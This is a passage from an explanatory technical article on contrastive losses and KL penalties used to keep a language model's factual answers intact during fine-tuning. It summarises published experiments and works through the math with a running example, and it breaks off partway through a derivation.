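# Contrastive losses and KL penalties for preserving a language model's factual behaviour during fine-tuning

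## How fine-tuning changes what a model says about facts

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, answer in a set format or handle a specialised subject. It can also cause a model to get facts wrong that it previously got right, such as the capital of a country or the author of a book. To limit this, researchers have proposed two additions to the training loss (the number that training reduces). A contrastive loss lowers the probability of hallucinations (generated statements that are false or that the input does not support) relative to correct text. A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, increases the loss when the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy.

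### Probabilities, training and the reference model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. To produce text, software can take the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often random draws pick less probable tokens, and a temperature of zero is the same as greedy decoding.

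Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with target responses. The loss on each target token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with probability 0.70 has a loss of 0.36 and one with probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to make the target tokens more probable. The loss doesn't depend on whether the target is true or on how the model's answers to other questions change.

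Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model generates a response, a scoring function scores it, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. The scoring function may be a second model that imitates human preferences or a program that checks a mathematical answer. Because a learned score only approximates what people want, the model can drift into repeating text or writing readable mathematics with badly wrong answers. Developers therefore commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

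The KL penalty measures change against the reference model, a copy of the model that training never alters. Developers usually save this copy just before fine-tuning. Both models process the same text, and the penalty grows with the gap between the probabilities they assign. The reference model keeps the model's earlier behaviour, including its mistakes.

KL divergence puts a number on that gap. For two distributions P and Q over the same possible answers,

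KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every answer x. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and, for simplicity, only three continuations are possible.

| Answer | Reference model | Tuned model | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
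| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.1469 | +0.2645 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.089 nats | 0.096 nats |

Forward KL, KL(reference ‖ tuned), weights each log ratio by the reference model's probability for that answer. Reverse KL, KL(tuned ‖ reference), uses the tuned model's probability instead. The two sums differ even in this mild case, which is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that practitioners often call it one. The choice between them matters more when an answer is likely under one model but has almost no probability under the other.

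Greedy decoding returns Canberra from both the original and the tuned model, so checking only the top answer would show no change. Under random sampling, the tuned model answers Sydney 45% of the time, up from 25% for the original.

### What counts as preserving factual behaviour

Writers on fine-tuning use "preservation" to describe at least three different aims, and a method can achieve one but not another.

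The narrowest aim is to preserve the model's correct answers. If the model correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital before fine-tuning, it should still do so afterwards, though its other probabilities may change. Losing correct answers through fine-tuning is called factual forgetting.

Preserving the whole output distribution is a stricter requirement, and it takes no account of which answers are true. A better tuned model might give Canberra 0.95, Sydney 0.04 and Melbourne 0.01. Its forward KL from the reference model would be 0.325 nats, more than three times that of the worse model in the table, so a KL penalty on this prompt would penalise the improvement more than the damage. This matters in practice because a base model (one that has had only pre-training, the first, large-scale stage of training) can absorb false beliefs, as Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stick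 to What You Know*, and staying close to the reference model preserves those too.

General skills, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, are the third thing people hope to keep. They are usually measured by capability retention, the share of earlier performance that remains on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. Skill scores are a poor guide to factual accuracy. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 15,000 instruction-following examples. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses, rose from 38.8 to 50.5 percent, but its accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 82.0 to 79.5 percent by the end of training.

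### Measuring factual forgetting

Counting the answers a model loses during fine-tuning requires knowing which questions it could answer before. One correct answer is weak evidence, since a slightly different prompt may produce a different answer. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a procedure called SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which puts each question to the base model with ten different prompts. Each prompt opens with four randomly chosen worked examples of the same type. For each prompt, the model gives one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. SLiCK then uses the pattern of correct answers to place the question in one of four categories.

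| Category | Base model's answers | Example, with the correct answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but some sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
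| Unknown | No answer of either kind is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The shares hold for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on EntityQuestions, a collection of short factual questions built from the Wikidata database, and would differ for another model or set of questions. In the Australia example, the tuned model gives Canberra and Sydney nearly equal probabilities, so a different set of worked examples could change the greedy answer, which might well move the question from HighlyKnown to MaybeKnown.

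Gekhman and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the answer on file. When they inspected 100 answers marked wrong, 90 were actually wrong, six were paraphrases of the answer on file, and four were more or less specific than it. The Unknown label proved reliable, because the model got at most 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions right, whichever category of question the team had trained it on.

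After sorting the questions, the researcher sets aside some facts that the model knows, fine-tunes it on others, and then asks about the ones set aside. These facts must be kept out of the training data because the model could otherwise memorise the answers during fine-tuning. A correct answer then has to draw on what the model learned earlier, and a newly wrong one counts as a loss of factual accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues also removed training examples that shared a subject or an answer with the test questions.

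"Hallucination" here has a narrower meaning than usual and refers to a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Counting these errors does not show whether the fact is gone from the model's parameters or is still there but the model fails to produce it. "Forgetting" in this literature therefore describes the model's answers, whether or not the fact remains in its parameters.

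### The finding that new facts displace old ones

John Schulman, in a 2023 talk, and several other researchers conjectured that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to hallucinate, because each such example trains it to give an answer with no basis in what it has learned. Gekhman and colleagues later tested this with training sets of 6,142 questions each, which covered the same 12 types of fact in the same proportions and differed only in their share of Unknown questions. They trained PaLM 2-S for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, long enough for it to reproduce every training answer.

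The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point the Unknown examples did little harm, and deleting them from the training set barely changed test accuracy. They did more harm as the model went on to fit them, and the harm grew with their share of the data.

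A linear regression over all the runs describes the relation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples fitted / all examples) − 8.3 · (Unknown examples fitted / all examples).

The regression fits closely, with an R² of 0.86. When half the training set is Unknown, learning all the Unknown examples should lower accuracy by about 8.3 × 0.5, or 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy in that setting also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0 percent at the best stopping point to 38.8 percent after full training. Because the regression drew on those runs, this agreement is only a consistency check.

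Overall accuracy hides much of what happens to well-established facts. Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one SLiCK category at a time and broke down the test results by category. Each table cell gives accuracy at the best stopping point and then after 50 epochs.

| Training questions | HighlyKnown test questions | All test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 98.7% → 98.4% | 40.5% → 40.0% |
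| MaybeKnown only | 98.4% → 97.5% | 43.6% → 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 95.0% → 73.5% | 39.2% → 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 95.6% → 55.8% | 37.5% → 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 98.0% → 95.5% | 43.5% → 41.8% |

Training on Unknown facts alone lowered the score on HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly under every greedy prompt, by nearly 40 points. The overall score fell by less than 12, partly because the model could never answer a third of the test questions, so its score on those could hardly fall. Small gains on the WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions also offset some of the loss. Fifty epochs on HighlyKnown facts (top row) barely changed the HighlyKnown score, so long training on its own does not explain the drop.

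Accuracy also fell on seven types of fact that were absent from the training data, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained types. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. This fits Schulman's idea that the model learns a general habit of ungrounded answering, though it does not rule out interference between stored facts. When the team replaced the Unknown answers with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8 percent from the best stopping point to the end of training, which also suggests a general habit. This figure is not comparable with the accuracies in the table because the model declined more than 40 percent of the questions.

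All of these results come from experiments on one model, using short answers and training that updated every parameter. Kaplan and colleagues have since reproduced the basic result on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B, and went on to test a KL penalty as a remedy. In the smallest model, accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93 percent, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training data contained no unknown facts.

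Their results also show how much the measured loss depends on which facts the researcher holds out. Accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones, dropping from about 64 to 43 percent in the smallest model, so a test restricted to HighlyKnown facts understates the damage. Training on HighlyKnown facts alone, which was supposedly harmless, cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from roughly 16 percent to under 5. Training only on what the model knows is a good way to preserve its firmest knowledge, but it apparently harms its weakest.

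Long answers need a different measure, because a biography contains dozens of claims and has no single correct wording. Becker and colleagues split such answers into separate claims and checked each against outside evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 crowd-written conversations, first as written and then after removing claims that the base model could not consistently recall. In biographies of 500 people, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0 to 56.2 percent. Much of this improvement came from more cautious answers, since refusals rose from 4 to 252 and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The measure also checks claims against outside evidence rather than the model's earlier answers, so a false claim may concern something the model never learned.

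### Where the input sets the standard

Image description needs another standard. Gekhman and colleagues follow an existing division between factuality hallucinations, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the input, as when a summary contradicts its document. They study only factuality hallucinations. Errors in captions are closer to faithfulness hallucinations. If a photograph shows an empty table and the caption mentions a cup, the caption is a hallucination whatever the model wrote about that photograph before, and an annotator can tell this from the picture alone.

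When a model describes images, its earlier answers are not a reliable standard. If a photograph shows an empty table and the model stops describing a cup on it, the model has improved, but a comparison with the reference model would show only that its output had changed. SLiCK has no direct counterpart here, because the model could not have learned the contents of a new photograph in pre-training and then forgotten them. It can lose the ability to interpret images, but that is a matter of capability retention. If the reference model often adds cups to empty tables, a KL penalty computed on its captions will help preserve that error.

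## Losses that push correct and hallucinated text apart

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the target answer, which lowers the probability of wrong answers only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one. This indirect effect can be weak for the wrong answers that matter most. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found on multiple-choice questions that training on correct answers alone did not significantly lower the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. The losses in this section act directly on wrong text. Some only lower its probability, while others compare it with a correct alternative.

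Contrastive decoding, despite its similar name, works at generation time rather than during training. It scores each candidate token by comparing two probability distributions, such as one computed with a supporting passage and one without it (Huang, 2026, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*). It does not change the model's weights, so it cannot cause factual forgetting. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reports that it amplified hallucinated object words more often than it suppressed them, but such failures are not evidence against contrastive training.

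### Penalising an unwanted token

The simplest of the training losses targets one token at a time. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed adding the term

L = −log(1 − p_h)

to the ordinary loss, where p_h is the probability of an unwanted token. The term is 0.22 when p_h is 0.2 and 2.3 when p_h is 0.9. It reaches zero only when the model gives the token no probability at all.

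Welleck and colleagues designed unlikelihood training to stop repetition, not false statements. They treated words from the preceding text as the unwanted tokens. In a second stage, the model generated continuations and training penalised the repeated sequences in them. Before training, 44.2 percent of the four-word sequences in greedy continuations of Wikipedia text were duplicates, compared with 5.8 percent afterwards and 0.6 percent in human text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts human text, rose only from 25.64 to 26.72.

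The same term can also penalise a wrong name or date, because nothing in the formula is specific to repetition. The term is still a common baseline. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), for example, applies it to prompts containing a negation, where the answer to the original prompt is now wrong.

The strength of the push depends on p_h, the probability the model gives the unwanted token. A language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of the unlikelihood term with respect to the unwanted token's logit is p_h. Gradient ascent, a cruder method, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss and so adds log p_h, a term with gradient 1 − p_h. For a token with probability 0.001, the unlikelihood gradient is 0.001 and the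 gradient-ascent one is 0.999. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest against text that the model almost never produces, and because its loss has no minimum, it keeps pushing as the probability approaches zero.

Unlikelihood training has the opposite weakness of pushing hardest against tokens the model is sure of. According to *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), applying it to every token of a flawed text also penalises ordinary grammatical words, and the loss grows without limit as p_h approaches 1, which often happens with punctuation and spaces. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", for example, it would penalise every word, although only "Sydney" is wrong.

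### Comparing whole summaries

Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, compared whole summaries instead of penalising single tokens. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, BART and PEGASUS, to summarise news articles. Each article came with a correct summary, a second correct version made by translating the first into German and back, and several erroneous summaries. The model's final-layer outputs, averaged over a summary's tokens and passed through a small extra network, gave a vector h for that summary. For two correct summaries i and j, the loss is

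L = −log [ exp(sim(h_i, h_j)) / Σ_k exp(sim(h_i, h_k)) ],

where sim is cosine similarity and k runs over all the article's summaries except i. The loss falls as the vectors of correct summaries move closer together and away from those of erroneous ones. Cao and Wang added it to the ordinary loss with equal weight.

The contrastive loss improved automatic measures only slightly over ordinary fine-tuning. QuestEval generates questions from the article and the summary, then checks whether the answers to each set can be found in the other text. With BART, the QuestEval score rose from 33.09 to 33.35 on XSum, a dataset of very short news summaries, and from 50.94 to 51.05 on CNN/Daily Mail. Unlikelihood training on the same erroneous summaries scored 32.01 and 50.82, both below ordinary fine-tuning. Across seven kinds of erroneous summary and two datasets, the contrastive loss beat unlikelihood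 training in 12 of 14 comparisons with BART and 11 of 14 with PEGASUS. However, the unlikelihood loss penalised every token of an erroneous summary, including the correct ones, so these results don't show the best that unlikelihood training can do.

Human judges saw a clearer difference. On 100 XSum articles, they rated the contrastive model's summary more factual than the ordinary model's in 31.3 percent of comparisons and less factual in 7.0 percent. They rated it more informative in 8.7 percent and less informative in 13.0 percent. Cao and Wang also observed slightly fewer statements that are true but absent from the article, which they call world knowledge. This may be an improvement for a summariser, but it suggests that training against unsupported text can also suppress true statements, which is a risk for a model that should keep its facts.

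The loss also does not identify which words made a summary wrong. It compares vectors and affects the probability of any particular word only indirectly.

### Penalising only the wrong words

*Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2022) applies the contrast to spans, which are short runs of words. Its method, MixCL, takes a true statement and replaces one span with a span of the same type from an irrelevant or false statement. In the paper's example, "Montreal, Quebec, Canada" replaces "Paris" in a sentence saying that the footballer Thierry Henry was born and raised in Paris. Tokens from the true statement contribute the ordinary loss, −log p, and only tokens from the inserted span contribute the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p).

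Sun and colleagues trained a BART model with 400 million parameters on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations that draw on Wikipedia articles. Three annotators judged whether its replies to 200 test examples were factually correct. Half the examples were on topics from the training data and half were on new topics. The model averaged 0.89 out of 1 on familiar topics, compared with 0.76 for a plain BART baseline, and 0.87 on new topics, compared with 0.82 for the baseline.

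Removing the span-level loss also did more harm on familiar topics. Knowledge-F1, the word overlap between a reply and the Wikipedia sentence it should draw on, fell from 22.3 to 19.1 on those topics and from 18.0 to 16.9 on new ones. Sun and colleagues tried to reduce knowledge forgetting with a third loss, which continued BART's original training on Wikipedia text, but they still list forgetting as a limitation. Removing this third loss hurt mainly on new topics.

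A span of several tokens also brings back the problem with confident predictions. Once the text contains "Montreal,", the model is nearly certain that "Quebec" follows, so the unlikelihood term pushes against "Quebec" almost at full strength. The error was choosing Montreal, but training works against a true association between the city and its province, at least in that context.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, applied span-level penalties to newer language models and to real errors made by such models. Four open models wrote the 111,897 training summaries from news articles and chat dialogues, and GPT-4o marked any spans that the source did not support. Summaries with no marked spans served as ordinary targets, and in the rest the penalty applied only to the marked tokens.

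The team compared unlikelihood training and gradient ascent with task vector negation, which fine-tunes one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then adds part of the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second's. The table shows G-Eval scores for the dialogue summaries. In G-Eval, GPT-4o rates how well a summary agrees with its source, and higher scores are better.

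| Model | Faithful summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.035 | 4.094 | 4.166 | 4.010 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.170 | 4.176 | 4.342 | 4.231 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.528 | 4.546 | 4.675 | 4.733 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.581 | 4.641 | 4.749 | 4.760 |

Gradient ascent helped only when the unfaithful summaries had a weight of 0.01. Larger weights made the results worse, to the point where the model could no longer write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still improved the scores at a weight of 0.7. This difference is expected, because the unlikelihood gradient shrinks toward zero as the unwanted token becomes less likely, while the gradient used in gradient ascent does not.

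GPT-4o both marked the training errors and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to GPT-4o's judgements. AlignScore, a separate measure of factual consistency, also rose, from 0.900 to 0.918 for Llama 3.1 8B with unlikelihood training. A third measure, BARTScore, rose for two models and fell for the other two. All three measure agreement with a source document, so they don't test whether the model kept the facts it knew without one.

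### The pairwise loss

Huang and colleagues left contrastive learning out of their comparison because it needs a correct token to set against each wrong one, and their data had none. When such pairs are available, the loss can compare the two probabilities directly. Let p_c be the model's probability for the correct phrase and p_h its probability for the hallucinated phrase, both after the same preceding text. If the model produces one of the two, the chance that it produces the correct one is p_c / (p_c + p_h). The pairwise loss is the negative logarithm of that chance:

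L = −log[ p_c / (p_c + p_h) ] = −log p_c + log(p_c + p_h).

Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters, and using the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p, gives

∇L = −∇log p_c + (p_c · ∇log p_c + p_h · ∇log p_h) / (p_c + p_h)
= −[ p_h / (p_c + p_h) ] · (∇log p_c − ∇log p_h).

A training step therefore raises log p_c and lowers log p_h equally, as far as the shared parameters allow. The size of the step depends on the weight p_h / (p_c + p_h), the chance that the model picks the wrong one of the two phrases. The Australian example from the previous section shows how this weight changes, with Canberra as the correct answer and Sydney as the hallucinated one.

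| Canberra | Sydney | Pairwise loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.642 | 0.474 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.263 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.040 |

The contrastive loss pushes correct and hallucinated text apart less strongly as the gap between their probabilities grows. Gradient ascent does not weaken this way. With probabilities of 0.95 for the correct text and 0.04 for the hallucinated text, the contrastive push is less than a tenth as strong as it is at 0.50 and 0.45.

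When each phrase is a single token, the ratio p_c / p_h depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the gradient of the pairwise loss is zero for every other logit. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) uses the same property to test whether contrastive decoding favours real objects over hallucinated ones.

HALVA, a method for models that describe images, combines this pairwise loss with a KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation has the same mathematical form as the pairwise loss, but measures each probability relative to the reference model's.

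### Where the hallucinated text comes from

All of these losses need examples of wrong text, which researchers call negatives. The easiest way to make one is to swap names. Cao and Wang took a sentence about an owl found in Flintshire and replaced the county with Bettisfield, another place in the same article. Among the errors a summariser made by wrongly combining material from the article, more than half involved names, so the swap imitates a common mistake, though it can't imitate errors that add information that isn't in the article.

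A language model can produce such errors by corrupting a true answer, for example when a developer instructs it to change one detail and leave the rest intact. Cao and Wang used an older version of this method. They masked the names in a correct summary and had BART fill the gaps without seeing the article. In a summary about an owl, BART placed the bird "in a field in South Yorkshire". They warn that text made this way can drift off topic, which makes it easy for a summariser to distinguish from correct text and less useful for training.

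The remaining source of negative examples is the model's own mistakes. In one summary Cao and Wang examined, BART named Manchester City as the opponent in a football match, which the article did not support. BART gave the first token of that name a probability of only 0.10, compared with 0.92 for "Wayne" in Wayne Rooney's name, which was also missing from the article but was correct. They therefore treated a summary as a negative if the first token of any name or number had a probability below a set threshold. Sun and colleagues had their model generate statements, used a separate program that judges whether one text follows from another to discard those that matched known facts, and kept the rest as negatives.

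The choice of negative matters because the gradient depends on how likely the model is to produce it. If p_c is 0.30 and p_h is one in a million, the pairwise weight is about 0.000003, so the example leaves the model almost unchanged. The unlikelihood gradient equals p_h, so it is also close to zero. "The capital of Australia is Tuesday" is certainly false, but it is a poor negative for a model that would never produce it. Sydney is far more useful because a model is more likely to give it as an answer.

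Experiments mostly favor realistic negatives. Hamdan and Yuret found that plausible near misses influenced training more than other wrong answers. When Sun and colleagues replaced their chosen negatives with random ones, Knowledge-F1 on familiar topics fell from 22.3 to 20.8. Leaving out only the model-generated negatives lowered it to 21.7. In Cao and Wang's human evaluation, training with the model's own low-confidence summaries as negatives beat ordinary fine-tuning on factuality in 31.3 percent of XSum comparisons, compared with 21.7 percent for unrelated summaries from the same training batch. This advantage didn't appear on CNN/Daily Mail, where the figures were 20.0 and 20.7 percent.

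A set of negatives may also suit one model better than another. In Huang and colleagues' data, Llama 3.2 1B wrote unsupported text in 83 percent of its dialogue summaries and Llama 3.1 8B in 30 percent. Many of the smaller model's errors are probably rare in the larger one. A model's errors also change during training, so negatives collected at the start can become too easy.

Labelling errors matter more when the negatives come from the model itself. Swapping a name in a true statement usually makes it false, but a generated statement has to be judged by a person or an automated system. If the judge marks a true statement as false, the loss penalises the model for a fact it got right. Huang and colleagues note that the reliability of GPT-4o's span labels is still an open question.

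### Phrases of unequal length

A phrase's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a longer phrase such as "Montreal, Quebec, Canada" tends to get a lower probability than a shorter one such as "Paris", regardless of meaning.

Suppose the model gives "Paris", a single token, a probability of 0.30, and gives the five tokens of the other phrase, commas included, probabilities of 0.05, 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.95. The product of those five is 0.040, so the pairwise loss is 0.125 and the pair already looks well separated.

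A common correction is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of adding them. The score of the Montreal phrase then becomes the geometric mean of its token probabilities, 0.525, while that of Paris stays at 0.30, and the loss rises to 1.01. The Montreal phrase now scores higher, although the model would produce "Paris" about seven and a half times as often. Four of the phrase's five tokens are nearly certain once the model has chosen Montreal, so they raise the average even though that choice was unlikely.

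The bias does most harm when it consistently favours either the correct or the hallucinated phrases across a dataset. If the correct phrases are usually longer, the summed version gives these pairs high losses and large gradients, and the model can learn to prefer longer wording as well as truer facts. If the correct phrases are usually shorter, most pairs have a low loss from the start and training changes little. Developers can avoid much of this problem by choosing pairs with the same number of tokens. They can also apply the loss only where the phrases first differ, in this example by comparing 0.30 for Paris with 0.05 for Montreal.

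### A low loss can hide a lost answer

Even with phrases of equal length, the pairwise loss controls only the ratio of p_c to p_h. Suppose the correct answer starts at 0.30 and the hallucinated one at 0.20, and training moves them to 0.03 and 0.002. The ratio rises from 1.5 to 15 and the loss falls from 0.511 to 0.065, but the correct answer is now ten times less likely. The two phrases together held half of the probability before training. Afterward, 96.8 percent belongs to other answers, any of which may be wrong. A model that kept the correct answer at 0.30 and lowered the hallucinated one to 0.02 would have the same loss.

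A contrastive loss can lower the probability of correct text along with that of hallucinated text because training adjusts shared parameters that affect many tokens at once. Correct and hallucinated phrases follow the same prompt and often have related meanings, so an update that lowers the probability of one can also lower that of the other. The loss still falls as long as the hallucinated phrase loses a larger share of its probability. If training could adjust the two logits independently, each step would raise the correct token's logit, lower the wrong one's and leave the rest unchanged.

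The problem would show up in the ordinary loss on the correct answer, −log p_c, which rises from 1.20 to 3.51 in this example. Partly for this reason, developers rarely train on the contrastive loss alone. Cao and Wang and Sun and colleagues all kept the ordinary loss. However, it protects only the answers in the training data, not the model's other facts.

A recent method for question answering combines several of these safeguards. Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, trained on questions that each came with a factual answer f and a hallucinated answer h. Writing CE for the average negative log-probability per token, their contrastive loss is

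L = (1 − μ) · CE(a) + μ · CE(f) − λ · CE(h) + β · KL(tuned ‖ reference),

where a is an abstention such as "I don't know". The coefficient μ rises during training, which shifts the emphasis from abstaining to answering. A second loss, on 27,000 other questions with correct answers, is meant to preserve general factual ability.

The term −λ · CE(h) applies gradient ascent to the loss on the hallucinated answer, so its gradient does not fade as the answers separate, unlike that of the pairwise loss. For Gemma 3 12B, the larger of the two models tested, the weight λ on moving away from the hallucinated answer was 1, while the weight μ on moving towards the correct one never exceeded 0.9. The other terms therefore had to keep the model stable.

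Siddiqui and colleagues trained a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors placed before each question, and left the model's weights unchanged. For Gemma, the prompt had about 1.2 million trainable parameters, or 0.009 percent of the model's size. Removing it restores the original model exactly, so any facts the prompt suppresses are unavailable only while it is in use.

GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Gemma's hallucination rate fell on all five test sets, by 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points, and its share of correct answers rose slightly on each. Llama 3.1 8B gave mixed results. Its hallucination rate fell from 52.0 to 41.3 percent on WebQuestions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, but rose on two other sets. On medical questions it hallucinated less and abstained more, but its share of correct answers fell from 22.0 to 19.0 percent.

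To find out which parts of the loss mattered, the team removed them one at a time and retrained Gemma's soft prompt. They tested each version on 217 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The full method hallucinated on 143 questions (65.9 percent) and the original model on 147 (67.7 percent). Without the contrastive loss the count was 152 (70.0 percent), and without either KL penalty it was 151 (69.6 percent). This order is what one would expect from the design, but the results differ by at most nine questions, too few to show how much each part contributes.

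## The KL penalty and the choices inside it

A contrastive loss and the ordinary loss used with it cover only the training data, so developers add a KL penalty to protect the model's other facts. How well it does so depends on the developer's choice of the direction of the divergence, the text on which to compare the models, the way to compute or estimate the divergence, and the reference model. Because of these choices, two penalties with the same coefficient can protect quite different facts.

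### Origins

Li and Hoiem (2016) introduced an early relative of the penalty, called learning without forgetting, to teach an image classifier a new task without access to its old training images. Before training, they ran the original network on the new task's images and recorded its outputs for the old task. They then trained on the new labels, with an extra loss that kept the old-task outputs close to the recorded ones. This extra loss is a forward KL, apart from a constant and some smoothing of the probabilities.

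The KL penalty used in reinforcement learning comes from control theory. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), Jaques and colleagues first applied it to sequence models in 2017, so that a model would keep what it had learned in pre-training while a task-specific reward changed its behaviour. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues used it in dialogue under the name KL control, and Ziegler and colleagues used it to fine-tune language models with a reward learned from human preferences. Most later work on human feedback has kept this form, a reverse KL on text the model generates during training.

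### Forward and reverse KL

With π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of an answer y and π(y) for the tuned model's, the two divergences defined earlier are

forward KL = Σ π_ref(y) · ln( π_ref(y) / π(y) ),

reverse KL = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Forward KL grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero for any answer that the reference model sometimes gives. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, points out that an answer the tuned model has dropped contributes exactly zero to reverse KL. Reverse KL still rises when an answer disappears, because its probability has to go to other answers. The rise is small if those answers were already plausible under the reference model and very large if the reference model almost never gave them.

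*Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a numerical case where the two directions give conflicting results. Its three reference probabilities happen to match those in the Australian example, so the table below uses the city names.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.172 | 1.708 |
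| Model B | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.503 | 0.969 |

Neither model reliably gives the correct answer any more. Forward KL is higher for model B, which almost never says Canberra, while reverse KL is higher for model A, which now gives an answer that was unlikely under the reference model. A reverse KL penalty therefore does little to stop a model from adopting a common misconception, because the reference model usually gives the misconception a fair probability already.

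The direction of the KL also affects how strongly the penalty discourages learning something new. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.001, and training raises it to 0.9 while shrinking all other answers' probabilities in proportion. The forward KL is 2.3 nats and the reverse KL is 5.9. If the initial probability had been one in a million, the forward KL would still be 2.3, but the reverse KL would be 12.1. Reverse KL therefore discourages correct answers that the reference model gave a low probability, as well as invented ones.

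A small KL divergence in either direction limits how much the probability of any single answer can change. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of at most δ means that no answer's probability has changed by more than √(δ/2), so 0.02 nats allows a change of at most ten percentage points. *TMPO* presents this bound as an advantage of forward KL, although it holds for reverse KL too. A ten-point change matters little for a fact at 0.95, but the bound would allow an answer that starts at 0.05 to fall to zero.

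*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) trades variety against precision using the α-divergences, which vary continuously from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. The names "forward" and "reverse" are not standard, so comparing papers requires checking their formulas. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization*, for instance, calls KL(tuned ‖ reference) the forward direction.

### The optimum of a KL-penalised reward

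In reinforcement learning, the penalised objective is the average reward r minus β times the reverse KL:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Without the penalty, the model that maximises expected reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse" and note that it would happen even with a perfect reward.

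With the penalty, the optimum has a closed form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β · [ ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) and collecting the constants gives

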